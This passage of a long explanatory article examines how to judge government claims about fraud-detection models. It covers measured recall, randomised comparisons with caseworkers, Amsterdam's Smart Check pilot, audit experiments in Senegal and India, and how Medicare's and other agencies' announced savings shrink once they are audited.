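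With fraud, the test could easily err in the other direction and overstate recall. If the invented agency plants 200 claims that copy known schemes and the system flags 190, measured recall is 95%, even if it misses all 1,600 claims that follow the unfamiliar scheme. Covert tests measure recall only for schemes the testers thought of. Managers can widen the range, for example by using AI to simulate how criminals might exploit a programme, as GAO also suggests, but they cannot know what they have left out. Tests of AI companies' misuse detectors have the same limitation. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a pass, because it proves that at least one scheme can get past the system.

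### How far to trust GAO's national totals

Nobody can audit a random sample of everything a government does, so analysts build a model instead. GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) estimates that the US government lost between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. GAO based the estimate on investigative data, inspectors general's reports and the confirmed fraud that agencies report to the White House budget office. Valid8 Financial's *GAO Report Reveals Staggering Government Fraud Losses* explains that GAO divided fraud into what courts had adjudicated, what agencies had detected but not proved, and what nobody had detected.

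GAO then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a plausible value for each uncertain quantity and adds up the total. The published range contains 90% of the results. This is a sensible way to combine uncertain numbers, but it cannot measure how much fraud goes undetected, so someone has to supply a plausible range for that amount.

Suppose an analyst assumes that the invented agency misses between 0.25 and 2 claims for every one it catches. Recall must then be between 33% and 80%. The answer would depend on that assumption however many times the analyst ran the simulation. GAO's estimate still has value because it rests on a great deal of real data about detected fraud, and giving a wide range is more honest than giving a single figure. But the range reflects uncertainty within the model, and the true figure could lie outside it if the assumptions about undetected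 fraud are wrong.

The 2024 estimate covers spending, and ASIS's *Government Loses Upwards of $500 Billion Each Year to Fraud* notes that it leaves out fraud against federal revenue. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates part of that missing amount, putting the cost of tax fraud at $116 billion to $304 billion a year, or about 2% to 6% of the tax owed for 2022. This figure combines IRS fraud cases, potential fraud within the tax gap, and tax evasion in the shadow economy, meaning business that people deliberately hide from the government.

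The second of these inputs is especially uncertain. The IRS's tax gap estimate includes a large adjustment for underreporting that examiners missed, and the agency lacks the data to separate deliberate evasion from honest mistakes. Any estimate of the fraud within the tax gap therefore depends on assumptions about how much underreporting exists and how much of it is deliberate.

GovIntegrity (2026), in *GAO Just Nearly Doubled the Federal Fraud Bill*, adds the two ranges to get $349 billion to $825 billion a year. It acknowledges that the studies cover different years and use different models, and that the spending estimate includes the pandemic, when fraud was unusually easy. The combined range is also probably too wide for the level of confidence that GAO attached to the spending estimate, because both estimates are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest at the same time unless their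 errors are closely linked.

Such totals are a poor basis for calculating recall. The IRS says its Return Review Program, which screens tax returns for signs of fraud, stopped $88 billion in invalid and potentially fraudulent refunds from 2018 to 2024, or about $12.6 billion a year. Dividing that annual figure by the sum of itself and GAO's estimate of annual losses would give a recall of 4% to 10%. But some of the blocked refunds may have been honest mistakes, and much of the estimated loss comes from people who hide income or never file a return, which a refund filter could not catch. GAO's totals are good enough to show that tax fraud is a very large problem, but to measure how much the filter misses, the IRS would have to audit a random sample of the refund claims it let through.

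## Comparing AI with the method it replaced

Even if the invented agency knew its system's precision and recall exactly, it could not tell whether the system was better than its previous method. If caseworkers were already catching 80% of wrongful claims with fewer wrong flags, the agency has paid for software that made things worse. To estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the system, it has to try another method on similar claims.

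### A fair comparison

Suppose the agency splits its 1,000,000 claims at random into four pools of 250,000 and uses a different method in each pool to pick 1,000 claims. The same investigators then examine all 4,000 claims without knowing how each one was chosen.

| Method of choosing | Claims investigated | Found wrongful |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random choice | 1,000 | 10 |
| Fixed rule, such as the largest claims from new claimants | 1,000 | 200 |
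| Caseworkers' judgement | 1,000 | 450 |
| Highest scores from the model | 1,000 | 500 |

The model found only 11% more wrongdoing than the caseworkers did. The 95% confidence interval for that advantage is about 6 to 94 extra wrongful claims per 1,000 investigated, so the advantage could be large or barely worth having. The press office could truthfully announce that AI finds 50 times as much wrongdoing as random checks, but the agency never relied on random checks.

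The number of investigations has to be equal. If a model flags 57,500 claims and caseworkers refer 5,000, the model will almost certainly find more wrongdoing because investigators open more files. The follow-up also has to be the same. If the agency gives the model's cases to its best team and the caseworkers' cases to trainees, it is partly comparing the teams. It should also record the money and hours involved, since a method can find many small errors but miss the expensive ones.

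### Trials, parallel runs and tests on later data

The four-pool comparison is a randomised trial. Because claims are assigned to methods at random, the pools should differ only by chance, and the agency can estimate how large those differences might be. A trial can also measure later results, such as money recovered, which depend on what staff do with the model's suggestions. But a trial takes time, and fraudsters may adapt after it ends. The pools can also affect each other. If inspectors close a sham company in one pool, its owner may open another that falls in a different pool.

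In a parallel run, the old and new methods assess the same cases at the same time, which shows how far they overlap. Suppose caseworkers and the model each pick 1,000 claims from the same pool, and investigators find 450 wrongful claims on the caseworkers' list and 500 on the model's, with 300 appearing on both. An agency that switched to the model would find 200 wrongful claims that the caseworkers missed, but miss 150 that they found. If it kept both methods, it would find 650 but have more files to investigate. A parallel run fails if investigators follow up only the caseworkers' choices, because nobody learns whether the model's other choices were right. It also can't show how staff will behave once they depend on the model.

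The cheapest option is to test the model on later data. Developers train it on data up to a certain date, then check its predictions against what happened afterwards. *A network and machine learning approach to detect Value Added Tax fraud* (2021) describes a test of this general kind in Bulgaria. Every month the tax authority's rules mark 15,000 returns as high-risk, further criteria reduce these to 500, and audits identify 100 taxpayers as involved in fraud. The researchers' model picked 200 taxpayers, of whom 100 joined the authority's list of risky taxpayers for the first time in December 2017. On the face of it, half of the model's choices were right, compared with a fifth of the authority's.

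This is promising, but the authority's own checks determined which cases counted as successes. Finding a fraudster whom inspectors had overlooked didn't count, and some of the other 100 taxpayers may have been guilty. A test on later data can show that a model would have found known offenders sooner or with fewer audits, but because of the selective labels problem, it can't show how many unknown offenders the model would have found.

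*Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, by Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, tries to address this problem using past audits of Italian sole proprietors. It estimates that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with the same number chosen by an algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. The proposal is modest, since inspectors would still choose nine audits in ten. But the gain is an estimate from past data, and achieving it would depend on inspectors pursuing the algorithm's cases as hard as their own.

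### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Officials more often compare results before and after introducing a system. Suppose the invented agency confirmed 4,000 wrongful claims last year and 6,000 this year, after it introduced the model. Over the same period, its number of investigators grew by 20% and the total number of wrongful claims, detected or not, rose by 25%. If confirmed cases rise in proportion to both, the agency should have expected 6,000 even without the model (4,000 × 1.2 × 1.25), so the model may have contributed nothing.

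A change in the law can have the same effect. If a new rule requires claimants to supply an extra document, payments made without it become improper, and the agency will find more improper payments whatever software it uses. The Treasury's sixfold increase is hard to interpret partly because the department was also serving new customers. Agencies may also buy a system after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better even without it.

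A comparison group makes it much easier to isolate the model's effect. The agency could introduce the model in half of its offices, chosen at random. If confirmed cases then rise by 60% in those offices and by 50% in the others, the model accounts for only about 10 percentage points of the 60% rise. If managers chose the offices, the agency should at least check that both groups had followed similar trends for several years beforehand.

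### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a model called Smart Check on people applying for welfare and was unusually open about the results. The city designed it to take over a caseworker's first look at each application and pick out those worth investigating. Investigators can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. They found no wrongdoing in more than half of their investigations of applications, according to a city adviser's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

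The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants while finding problems in a larger share of them, to outperform its caseworkers, and to avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and prevent up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up contributions from individual features so that people can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, any previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

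The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the code, points out two weaknesses in this data. First, the city admitted that judging a case "investigation worthy" was partly subjective. Second, more than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with, so the model learned from a population in which problems were far more common than in real life.

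Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The city found that the model had wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

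The direction of the bias depended on the measure. When the original model flagged a Dutch applicant, it was wrong 39.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a non-Dutch applicant, so by this measure it was biased against Dutch applicants. Amsterdam chose its own measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The city also tested its caseworkers, which governments rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

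To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that deserved investigation, they gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones. They did the reverse among cases that didn't deserve it. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications.

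| The city's aim | Before the pilot | In the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate fewer people | Expected a reduction | Investigations increased |
| Choose better than caseworkers | 20% more accurate in internal tests | About the same as caseworkers |
| Spread wrong flags evenly | Nearly equal by nationality after correction | More wrong flags for Dutch nationals, and 22% more for women than for men |

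Lighthouse Reports thinks investigations increased because the model's threshold was too low, which is unsurprising given that most cases in its training data deserved investigation. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not necessarily have made the model better than caseworkers at choosing cases.

The new bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of them all, or 160 people. A 22% difference would then mean that 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would appear by chance nearly one time in five. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, and the arithmetic supports that. But he accepted that the city could not definitely say the model wasn't discriminating,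 and more testing would have exposed more applicants to that risk.

The comparison with caseworkers was also weaker than it looks. Lighthouse Reports found that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. According to the Pulitzer Center account, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. The accounts may differ because enforcement staff checked the model's labels, as the city describes in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. That is a useful safeguard, but staff who check the model's choices are not selecting applications independently. The city probably compared the pilot with caseworkers' earlier performance.

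Amsterdam could have sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers instead. But caseworkers usually flagged about 7% of applications, so they would have flagged only about 56 of 800, too few for a precise comparison. A fair test would have needed a longer pilot as well as random assignment.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Welfare recipients on the city's Participation Council had opposed it from early on, arguing that it was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

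The city went back to its caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. This was defensible because the model had shown no advantage, but the caseworkers' bias still needs correcting. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that it can choose applications "better than a staff member". The entry does not mention that the pilot's results contradicted this.

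### Tax audits in Senegal

Senegal's tax authority ran the old and new methods side by side. Inspectors had always chosen which firms to audit at their own discretion. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that began with the 2018 audit programme. For full audits, in which a team visits the firm, inspectors chose half the cases and the rest came from a risk score. For desk audits, done from the office, inspectors chose 45% of the cases, another 45% came from the score, and the researchers drew the last 10% at random.

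The score came from a fixed formula that inspectors could understand, not from machine learning. The formula compared each firm's tax declarations with outside information, such as customs records and government payments, and identified firms whose figures were very different from those of similar firms.

*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) found that inspectors selected audits better than an algorithm did. The algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place, detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. The size of the gap in detected evasion is uncertain, because it was 89% in an earlier abstract, and rates of evasion were similar under both methods in the 2022 version. Even in that version, the inspectors' cases produced more money in total because the inspectors chose larger firms.

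The score may have selected worse cases, but inspectors may also have pursued those cases less seriously. They carried out both sets of audits, and nobody changed their pay or career incentives to encourage equal effort on each. In the 2022 version, among audits that inspectors had started, those based on the score were 5 percentage points less likely to uncover evasion. This suggests that selection was part of the problem, though it doesn't rule out a lack of effort. The distinction may not matter much to the tax authority in the short run, because it has to work with its current inspectors. But a developer who wants to improve the score would need a trial in which inspectors did not know whether the score had selected each case.

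The score was more likely than inspectors to uncover evasion when outside data about a firm existed. Such data covered only around 28% of taxpayers, and the inspectors' local knowledge seems to have been more useful for the rest. Bachas and colleagues estimated that even a machine learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. The result is therefore better evidence about sparse data than about algorithms in general. *Discretion versus algorithms* (2026), an experiment on valuing property for tax in Dakar, Senegal's capital, is more favourable to algorithms, but valuing a building is a very different task from guessing which firm is hiding income.

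### Bogus firms in India

A model can also pick the right cases and still make little difference. Under value added tax, a firm pays tax on its sales minus its purchases. A "bogus" firm exists only on paper and issues false receipts, which genuine firms use to overstate their purchases and pay less tax.

In *Catching Value Added Tax evaders in Delhi using Machine Learning*, Mahajan, Mittal and Reich (2019) trained a model on Delhi's tax returns to find bogus firms. Low profit margins, in a firm and in its trading partners, were one warning sign. The researchers expected at least 75% of the model's top 400 suspects to be bogus. They also planned to train the model only on what officials knew at an earlier date, then count how many of its suspects later lost their registrations.

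Delhi's officials recorded the firms whose registrations they cancelled, but kept no organised record of the firms they had inspected and found genuine. They therefore could not calculate their own success rate or say how much better 75% would be. An agency that plans to buy a model should start recording unsuccessful inspections well before it gets the model.

In a later field trial, described in *Is Model Accuracy Enough*, Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) sent inspectors to firms that the model flagged as suspicious, except for a randomly selected group. The trial probably took place in Punjab, where ICTD, a research centre on taxation in developing countries, had announced plans to work, according to its *Improving state taxation capacity using administrative data*. The model was accurate in the field as well as in simulations, but the inspections did not significantly increase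 cancelled registrations or recovered tax.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model picks 200 firms, 150 of them bogus, and inspectors visit a random half. Officials later cancel the registrations of 60 inspected firms and 55 uninspected ones, perhaps because the latter had stopped filing returns. The inspections then led to only about 5 extra cancellations. Without the uninspected group for comparison, the tax department could have credited AI with all 60.

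Barwahwala and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant increase to selection bias and the difficulty of fitting the model into the department's existing procedures. This result does not prove that the effect was zero, because a trial can be too small to detect a modest one. But the trial shows that an accurate model is not enough if officials don't act on its findings, or would have acted without them.

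### Predicting corruption

An inspector can visit an address and see that a company does not exist. Corruption is harder to confirm, so it is also harder to tell whether a model has found it. The simplest systems use "red flags" in public contracts, such as a tender with a single bidder, a very short deadline for bids, or a price just below the level that requires open competition. Most of these are fixed rules, and each can have an innocent explanation. For example, a tender may have a single bidder because a remote town has only one builder. To test such a system, auditors could examine equal numbers of flagged and unflagged contracts without knowing which were which.

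Other models predict where corruption will occur. In *Gotham City*, de Blasio, D'Ignazio and Letta used Italian police records to predict which municipalities would have corruption offences. Using data from 2011, their model correctly identified more than 70% of the municipalities where police recorded such offences from 2012 to 2014. Such predictions could help the police plan, but the 70% figure measures agreement with later police work. If police never investigate a corrupt mayor's office, the town counts as clean, and a correct prediction of corruption there counts as an error.

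Brazil has better data because its federal government chose many municipalities for audit by lottery. Ash, Galletta and Giommoni, in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*, trained a model on municipal budgets and the results of those audits. They estimated that audits guided by the model would find almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the same number of random audits. The lottery removes bias in who gets audited but not in what auditors notice. The estimate compares the model with random selection, so it doesn't show whether the model would choose better than experienced auditors.

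In Senegal, choosing audits with the algorithm did not reduce corruption, although some reformers hope that algorithms will do so by taking decisions away from officials who might accept bribes. Inspectors still carried out the audits, so they could presumably still ask for bribes. *Countering customs fraud and corruption with machine learning*, from IGC, a research centre on economic growth, describes a randomised trial in Paraguay of a model that predicts which importers are evading tax. The trial is scheduled to run until September 2026. IGC credits the approach with better accuracy and shorter delays, but the trial is needed to show whether it also raises revenue.

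### Whether telephone records stopped terrorist plots

Terrorist plots are too rare for a randomised trial, but a reviewer with access to the files can ask what would have happened without the system in each claimed success. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, did this in 2014 for the National Security Agency's (NSA) bulk collection of telephone records. The programme did not depend on AI. The NSA stored records of who called whom, when and for how long, and analysts searched them for the contacts of suspicious numbers.

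After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, officials defended it by citing 54 terrorism cases in which surveillance had helped. Most of those cases involved a different programme, which collected the communications of foreigners abroad. Only 12 involved the telephone records. The board, which had access to classified material, examined what the records had added in those 12 cases to what investigators already knew or could have learned in other ways.

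The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In one case in seven years, the programme had arguably helped identify an unknown terrorism suspect. He had sent money to a Somali militant group but was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him without the programme. In other cases, the records largely repeated information the FBI had obtained by other means.

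Two of the board's five members disagreed with much of its assessment. They thought counting foiled plots was too narrow a test, because the records could also help investigators rule out a connection or decide which leads to follow first. That is reasonable, but officials could test those benefits too, for example by recording how much time a search saved and what investigators did differently as a result.

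A fraud agency can review its successes in the same way. Suppose the invented agency takes a random sample of 100 of the 8,000 wrongful claims that its model flagged, and finds that a tip-off or an older rule had already identified 70 of them. The agency can credit the model with at most 30 of the 100. The same share of all 8,000 is about 2,400 claims, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1,700 to 3,100.

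## Auditing claims of money saved

A model may find wrongdoing that nobody else would have found and still save little money, because the money may already be gone or the investigations may cost more than they bring in. Announced savings are usually based on the value of every case that a system flagged or staff acted on. A reader has to work down from that total to the amount the public kept.

### From the headline to the net figure

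If every claim at the invented agency is worth $5,000, the 57,500 flagged claims are worth $287.5 million. The press office could then announce that AI had "identified" that much suspected fraud.

| Step | Assumption | Amount left |
|---|---|---:|
| Flagged | 57,500 claims at $5,000 each | $287.5m |
| Confirmed | Reviewers find wrongdoing in 8,000 claims | $40.0m |
| Kept or recovered | The agency stops half before payment and recovers 15% of the rest | $23.0m |
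| Not caught anyway | Tip-offs and older rules would have found 70% | $6.9m |
| Counted once | Another unit has already reported $0.9m of this | $6.0m |
| After costs | Software costs $1.7m and reviewing the flags costs $2.3m | $2.0m |

The agency gets back $1.50 for every dollar it spends, which is a respectable result. If it divided the flagged amount by the same costs, it could claim a return of $72 for every dollar.

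Most agencies report a figure from the middle of this table. Medicare officials use "identified savings" for all the money linked to the cases they acted on, and "adjusted savings" for the part they can reasonably expect to recover or avoid paying. Adjusted savings are much closer to the amount actually saved, but they still need a deduction for costs and for wrongdoing that someone would have caught anyway.

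### Medicare's Fraud Prevention System

The best-documented audit of this kind concerns the Fraud Prevention System, which CMS launched in June 2011. It screens claims nationwide before payment and sends contractors leads about suspicious providers to investigate. Congress required the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) to certify the savings for the first three years. GAO counts all three years as certified, but HHS OIG's *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Its Processes* (2019) states that the inspector general could not verify the first year's figures.

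The figures for the other two years come from CMS's *Report to Congress Fraud Prevention System Second Implementation Year* (2014), HHS OIG's *The Fraud Prevention System Increased Recovery and Prevention of Improper Medicare Payments* (2015), and later audits.

| | Year two (October 2012 to September 2013) | Year three (2014) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Savings that contractors reported | $299m | $586m |
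| Identified savings, certified | $210.7m | $454.0m |
| Adjusted savings, certified | $54.2m | $133.2m |
| Costs | $40.5m | $46.9m |
| Return per dollar, identified | $5.20 | $9.70 |
| Return per dollar, adjusted | $1.34 | $2.84 |

CMS advertised a return of more than $5 for every $1 spent on the Fraud Prevention System in its second year. HHS OIG's *The Fraud Prevention System Identified Millions in Medicare Savings* certified the $210.7 million behind that claim as identified savings, but certified a return of only $1.34 for every $1.

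The HHS inspector general reduced the contractors' figures in two stages, first checking whether the system had contributed to each saving examined. One contractor credited the system with an entire saving of $981,000. But the contractor had opened the investigation after analysing its own data, and was already acting against the provider when an analyst noticed that the system had also produced a lead. Over the two years, the inspector general declined to certify about $221 million.

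The auditors then applied adjustment factors, which CMS had calculated from past experience. For cases referred to law enforcement, CMS started from GAO's finding that 11.8% had ended in a conviction or plea. CMS then calculated that courts had ordered defendants in such cases to pay 49.7% of the contractors' estimates. Multiplying the two gives 5.9%, so CMS expected to recover about $6 of every $100 it referred. For overpayments, it used each contractor's collection record, which ranged from 9% to 40%. For blocked claims, it allowed for successful appeals and for the difference between what providers bill and what Medicare pays.

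| Action in year three | Identified | Share expected to be kept | Adjusted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Referring cases to law enforcement | $142.3m | 6% | $8.4m |
| Demanding overpayments back | $134.8m | 15% | $20.8m |
| Revoking billing privileges | $135.6m | 55% | $75.2m |
| Blocking claims before payment | $31.5m | 61% | $19.4m |
| Suspending payments | $9.8m | 96% | $9.5m |

The first two actions are attempts to recover money that Medicare has already paid. They made up 61% of identified savings but only 22% of adjusted savings.

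Recovery is difficult partly because providers may have closed, run out of money or disappeared. In one case HHS OIG describes, the collecting contractor recovered none of an overpayment of about $1.8 million, because by the following month the provider was no longer receiving Medicare payments that could be withheld. In another, an appeal reduced a $5.5 million overpayment by $3.8 million. CMS counted the full amount as identified savings in both cases. The collecting contractors thought they could have recovered more in some cases if investigators had sent those cases sooner.

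Some of the claimed savings were also doubtful from the start because CMS had no standard way to value a referral to law enforcement. One contractor applied a 65% denial rate from an earlier, limited review to $970,000 in payments to a provider and reported about $630,000 in savings. Law enforcement declined the case, and when the contractor calculated the overpayments properly, they came to about $4,000. HHS OIG recorded in August 2020 that CMS had since introduced a uniform method.

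Even the certified figures do not show exactly how much the system added. The auditors did not divide the credit when several sources contributed to a case, so the system got full credit for one $16 million saving that it had only helped to find. Of the $133.2 million in adjusted savings for year three, $47.4 million came from investigations that were already under way. Excluding that amount, the return would be $1.83 per dollar spent instead of $2.84. The true return is probably between the two, but it could be lower if investigators would soon have found many of the system's own cases by other means.

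The costs matter just as much when the return is close to $1. CMS estimated that investigating the system's leads cost $4.0 million in year two, but the figure for investigating contractors in year three was $21.6 million. The workload may well have grown, but if investigations in year two had cost $21.6 million, the return would have been about $0.93, a loss. On the other hand, CMS regards its adjustment factors as conservative. For instance, it based its allowance for appeals on a random sample of claims, though claims blocked on suspicion of fraud should be less likely to win on appeal.

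### Which figure should guide decisions

CMS told Congress that it would judge the system mainly by identified savings. It argued that money is hardest to recover from the worst offenders, who may have no real patients and may have moved the proceeds abroad. If contractors were rewarded for recoveries, they might neglect sham clinics and pursue established ones that overcharge.

That danger is real, but adjusted savings include more than recovered money. In year three, $104 million of the $133.2 million was money Medicare expected not to pay out, so a contractor that shut down a sham clinic early would score well on this measure. HHS OIG replied that identified savings cannot show a true return on investment, because Medicare keeps only part of the money. The inspector general had the better argument for the purpose of deciding whether to expand the system.

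The choice also affects which models CMS keeps. HHS OIG's *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Performance Measures* (2017) counted 89 models in the system at the end of 2015. Of these, 46 looked for anomalies, 30 applied rules, 4 looked for links between suspects and 9 made predictions from past fraud cases. CMS could not trace savings to the model that produced the lead, so it judged each model by how often investigators found its leads suspicious. Some of those suspicious leads resulted in no action. Contractors also gave CMS feedback on the models, based on savings that the inspector general had refused to certify.

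HHS OIG recommended comparing each model's identified and adjusted savings, because a large gap may mean that the model flags providers too late. Suppose one model identifies $10 million in savings and Medicare keeps $6 million, while another identifies $20 million and Medicare keeps $2 million. The second model identifies twice as much but saves a third as much. Comparing the figures would reveal this gap, and CMS might then be able to fix the model by running it on more recent claims. CMS agreed with the recommendation and said that a new version of the system, launched in March 2017, could trace savings to individual models.

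In its public reports, however, CMS went back to reporting identified savings as soon as the legal requirement for certification ended. It claimed $654.8 million for 2015, a return of almost $11.50 per dollar. CMS's *Fraud Prevention System Return on Investment Fourth Implementation Year* says that the inspector general had certified the methodology. But the inspector general did not certify the 2015 amount, and about 65% of it came from attempts to recover money. If Medicare kept the same shares of identified savings as in 2014, adjusted savings would have been roughly $180 million, or about $3 per dollar, which would still be a good return.

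### What recent claims document

Of the $1.6 billion in laboratory savings that CMS announced in August 2026, it attributed $732 million to revoking 157 laboratories, over $500 million to suspending payments, $276 million to recouped money and $127 million to law enforcement referrals. Only the $276 million, about 17% of the total, is money CMS says it got back. A referral does not stop a payment by itself, so it is unclear why the $127 million counts as "prevented".

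The categories may also overlap. For the 14 laboratories with one owner, CMS was holding $12 million in suspended payments, had recouped another $7 million and had revoked 11 of them. The same laboratories could contribute to three of the four amounts, and the announcement does not explain how CMS avoided counting money twice. The White House's Fraud Ledger has the same problem on a larger scale.

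A month earlier, CMS (2026) had publicised the results of a "war room" on fraud in Medicaid. Kim Brandt, the agency's chief operating officer, summed them up as "Fifty providers and $203 million in just 88 days". CMS avoided double-counting seven providers that had faced both federal and state action. But the $203 million is what Medicaid had paid the 50 providers since January 2025. It may include payments for legitimate care, and the government had already spent it.

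CMS's largest claim is that it saved Medicare $42 billion in fiscal year 2025. *Medicare's new approach to halting fraud is paying off*, a Star-Telegram commentary by Brandt and the agency's administrator, Mehmet Oz, puts the return at more than $22 per dollar and attributes nearly 70% of the savings to prevention. It also reports that investigations upheld 80% of the suspensions that home health and hospice providers challenged. That rate is better than many systems achieve, but it suggests that about one in five challenged suspensions was not upheld. A net savings figure should exclude the money involved in those suspensions.

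The $42 billion covers waste and abuse as well as fraud. It was almost 60% more than the year before, which implies about $26 billion for 2024. GAO's *Medicare* (2026) reports that CMS estimates it prevented $11.9 billion in potentially fraudulent payments over the three years to 2024, an average of about $4 billion a year. The two totals may have been calculated differently, but most of the larger one was probably not fraud.

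The US Education Department has claimed $1 billion in savings on student aid, which it links to stricter identity checks, according to Fox News' *The Dept of Education has become the 'epitome of grift'*. By November 2026, Federal News Network's *CMS, Education tout data-driven fraud prevention savings* (2026) had grouped the department with CMS as agencies that emphasise prevention over "pay-and-chase", or paying first and trying to recover the money later. Checking identity before paying is a sensible way to stop fraud, but an applicant who gives up at that point may be a criminal using a stolen name or a student who lacks the right documents. To calculate the net saving, the department would have to follow up a sample of these applicants and subtract the fraud that colleges would have caught themselves.

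It would be wrong to add the $270 million that Mack (2026) describes in *Treasury identifies $270 million in suspicious activity*. The Treasury flagged that money as possibly linked to student aid fraud and referred it to investigators, so it belongs only on the first line of the invented agency's table. Some of it may also involve applicants the Education Department has already counted.

The British government announced in September 2025 that its anti-fraud teams had saved about £480 million in the year to April, up from £373 million. Min reports in *UK says 'high-tech push' saved over €550 million in public fraud* that the teams did this by comparing data held by different departments. About £186 million involved pandemic grants and loans, £68 million pensions and £36 million council tax. The government presented AI alongside these results, but it was only then launching its AI tool, which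 looks for weaknesses in new policies rather than for fraudulent claims. In early tests the tool cut the time staff needed to identify fraud risks by 80%, but this can't explain any of the £480 million.

| Claim | What it documents | What a net figure still needs |
|---|---|---|
| CMS, laboratories: $1.6bn | Type of action, money recouped | Overlaps, expected recoveries, costs |
| CMS, all Medicare: $42bn | Share from prevention, return on spending | Adjusted savings, split between fraud and error |
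| Education Department: $1bn | Amount, type of check | Share of blocked applicants who were fraudulent |
| UK government: £480m | Previous year's total, main programmes | Costs, what older checks would have found |

In Britain, the Public Sector Fraud Authority's expert panel reviews how public bodies calculated such figures. The panel can stop one department from assuming that a fraud would have lasted five years while another assumes six months, and its members have less to gain from a large total than the department does. But checking a calculation doesn't establish whether the cases were actually fraud. If a department wrongly treats honest claimants as fraudsters, the panel could approve its arithmetic and still endorse a figure that is far too high.

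The British government has also estimated that it could save £6 billion by using data analytics better against fraud and error. The National Audit Office urged caution about this figure, which is more than 12 times the £480 million. It comes from an even earlier stage than a flagged amount, because nobody has yet identified the cases. Departments would also have to pay for systems and staff before saving any money.

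### Payments that never happened

Stopping a fraudulent payment is usually better than trying to recover it. In the $4 billion urinary catheter scheme, CMS says it kept over 99% of the money from going out by suspending payments to the suppliers. If it had paid first, it would probably have recovered very little. But a prevented payment is harder to measure than a recovered one, because someone has to estimate what would otherwise have happened.

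Analysts usually compare spending before and after an intervention. Suppose Medicare revokes the billing privileges of a clinic that has been billing $100,000 a month. To estimate the savings over the next year, an analyst must assume a trend in what the clinic would have billed.

| Assumed billing without the revocation | "Prevented" over 12 months |
|---|---:|
| Grows by 10% a month | $2.35m |
| Stays at $100,000 a month | $1.20m |
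| Falls by 10% a month | $0.65m |
| Stays level, but the clinic closes after three months | $0.30m |

The largest estimate is almost eight times the smallest, although the clinic's past bills are the same in each case. Fraudulent billing often grows quickly and then stops when the owner disappears, so extending a recent rise over a whole year can produce a very large claimed saving on bills that would never have been sent.

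CMS used a more careful version for the Fraud Prevention System. It checked how much similar care the patients of revoked providers later received from others. If Medicare had paid an agency $1 million for its patients, and other agencies then billed $760,000 for the same people, CMS treated the $760,000 as legitimate care and counted the other $240,000 as saved. In year two, it counted 24% of the avoided billing as saved for home health agencies and 52% for doctors and other outpatient services.

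CMS thought this method would understate savings, because it could count some of the revoked provider's false bills as legitimate. The method could also overstate savings. If a patient who needed home care can't find another agency, Medicare spends less, and the calculation counts the missing care as prevented fraud.

A small pilot shows how impressive before-and-after figures can look. The system flagged a chiropractor whose billing did not fit Medicare's rules. A contractor wrote and telephoned to explain the policy, and the billing changed the next month. CMS expected this to save over $135,200 in a year, and such calls cost less than $350 for each provider who changed after the first call. That is a return of almost $400 per dollar spent, assuming the chiropractor would otherwise have kept billing the same way and all the billing that stopped was improper. The contractor approached only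 eight providers, and four changed their billing within a month. It chose them because their billing looked unusual, and unusually high billing often falls without any intervention. Contacting a random half of such providers and leaving the rest alone for a few months would show how much of the drop came from the calls.

Projections of this kind now make up most of Medicare's totals. Of the $11.9 billion that CMS says it prevented from 2022 to 2024, 89% comes from two categories that GAO labels as projections: revocations and similar actions ($7.96 billion) and payment suspensions ($2.58 billion). Another $554 million is money that courts may order defendants to pay. GAO found the data reliable enough to report, but it did not certify CMS's estimates.

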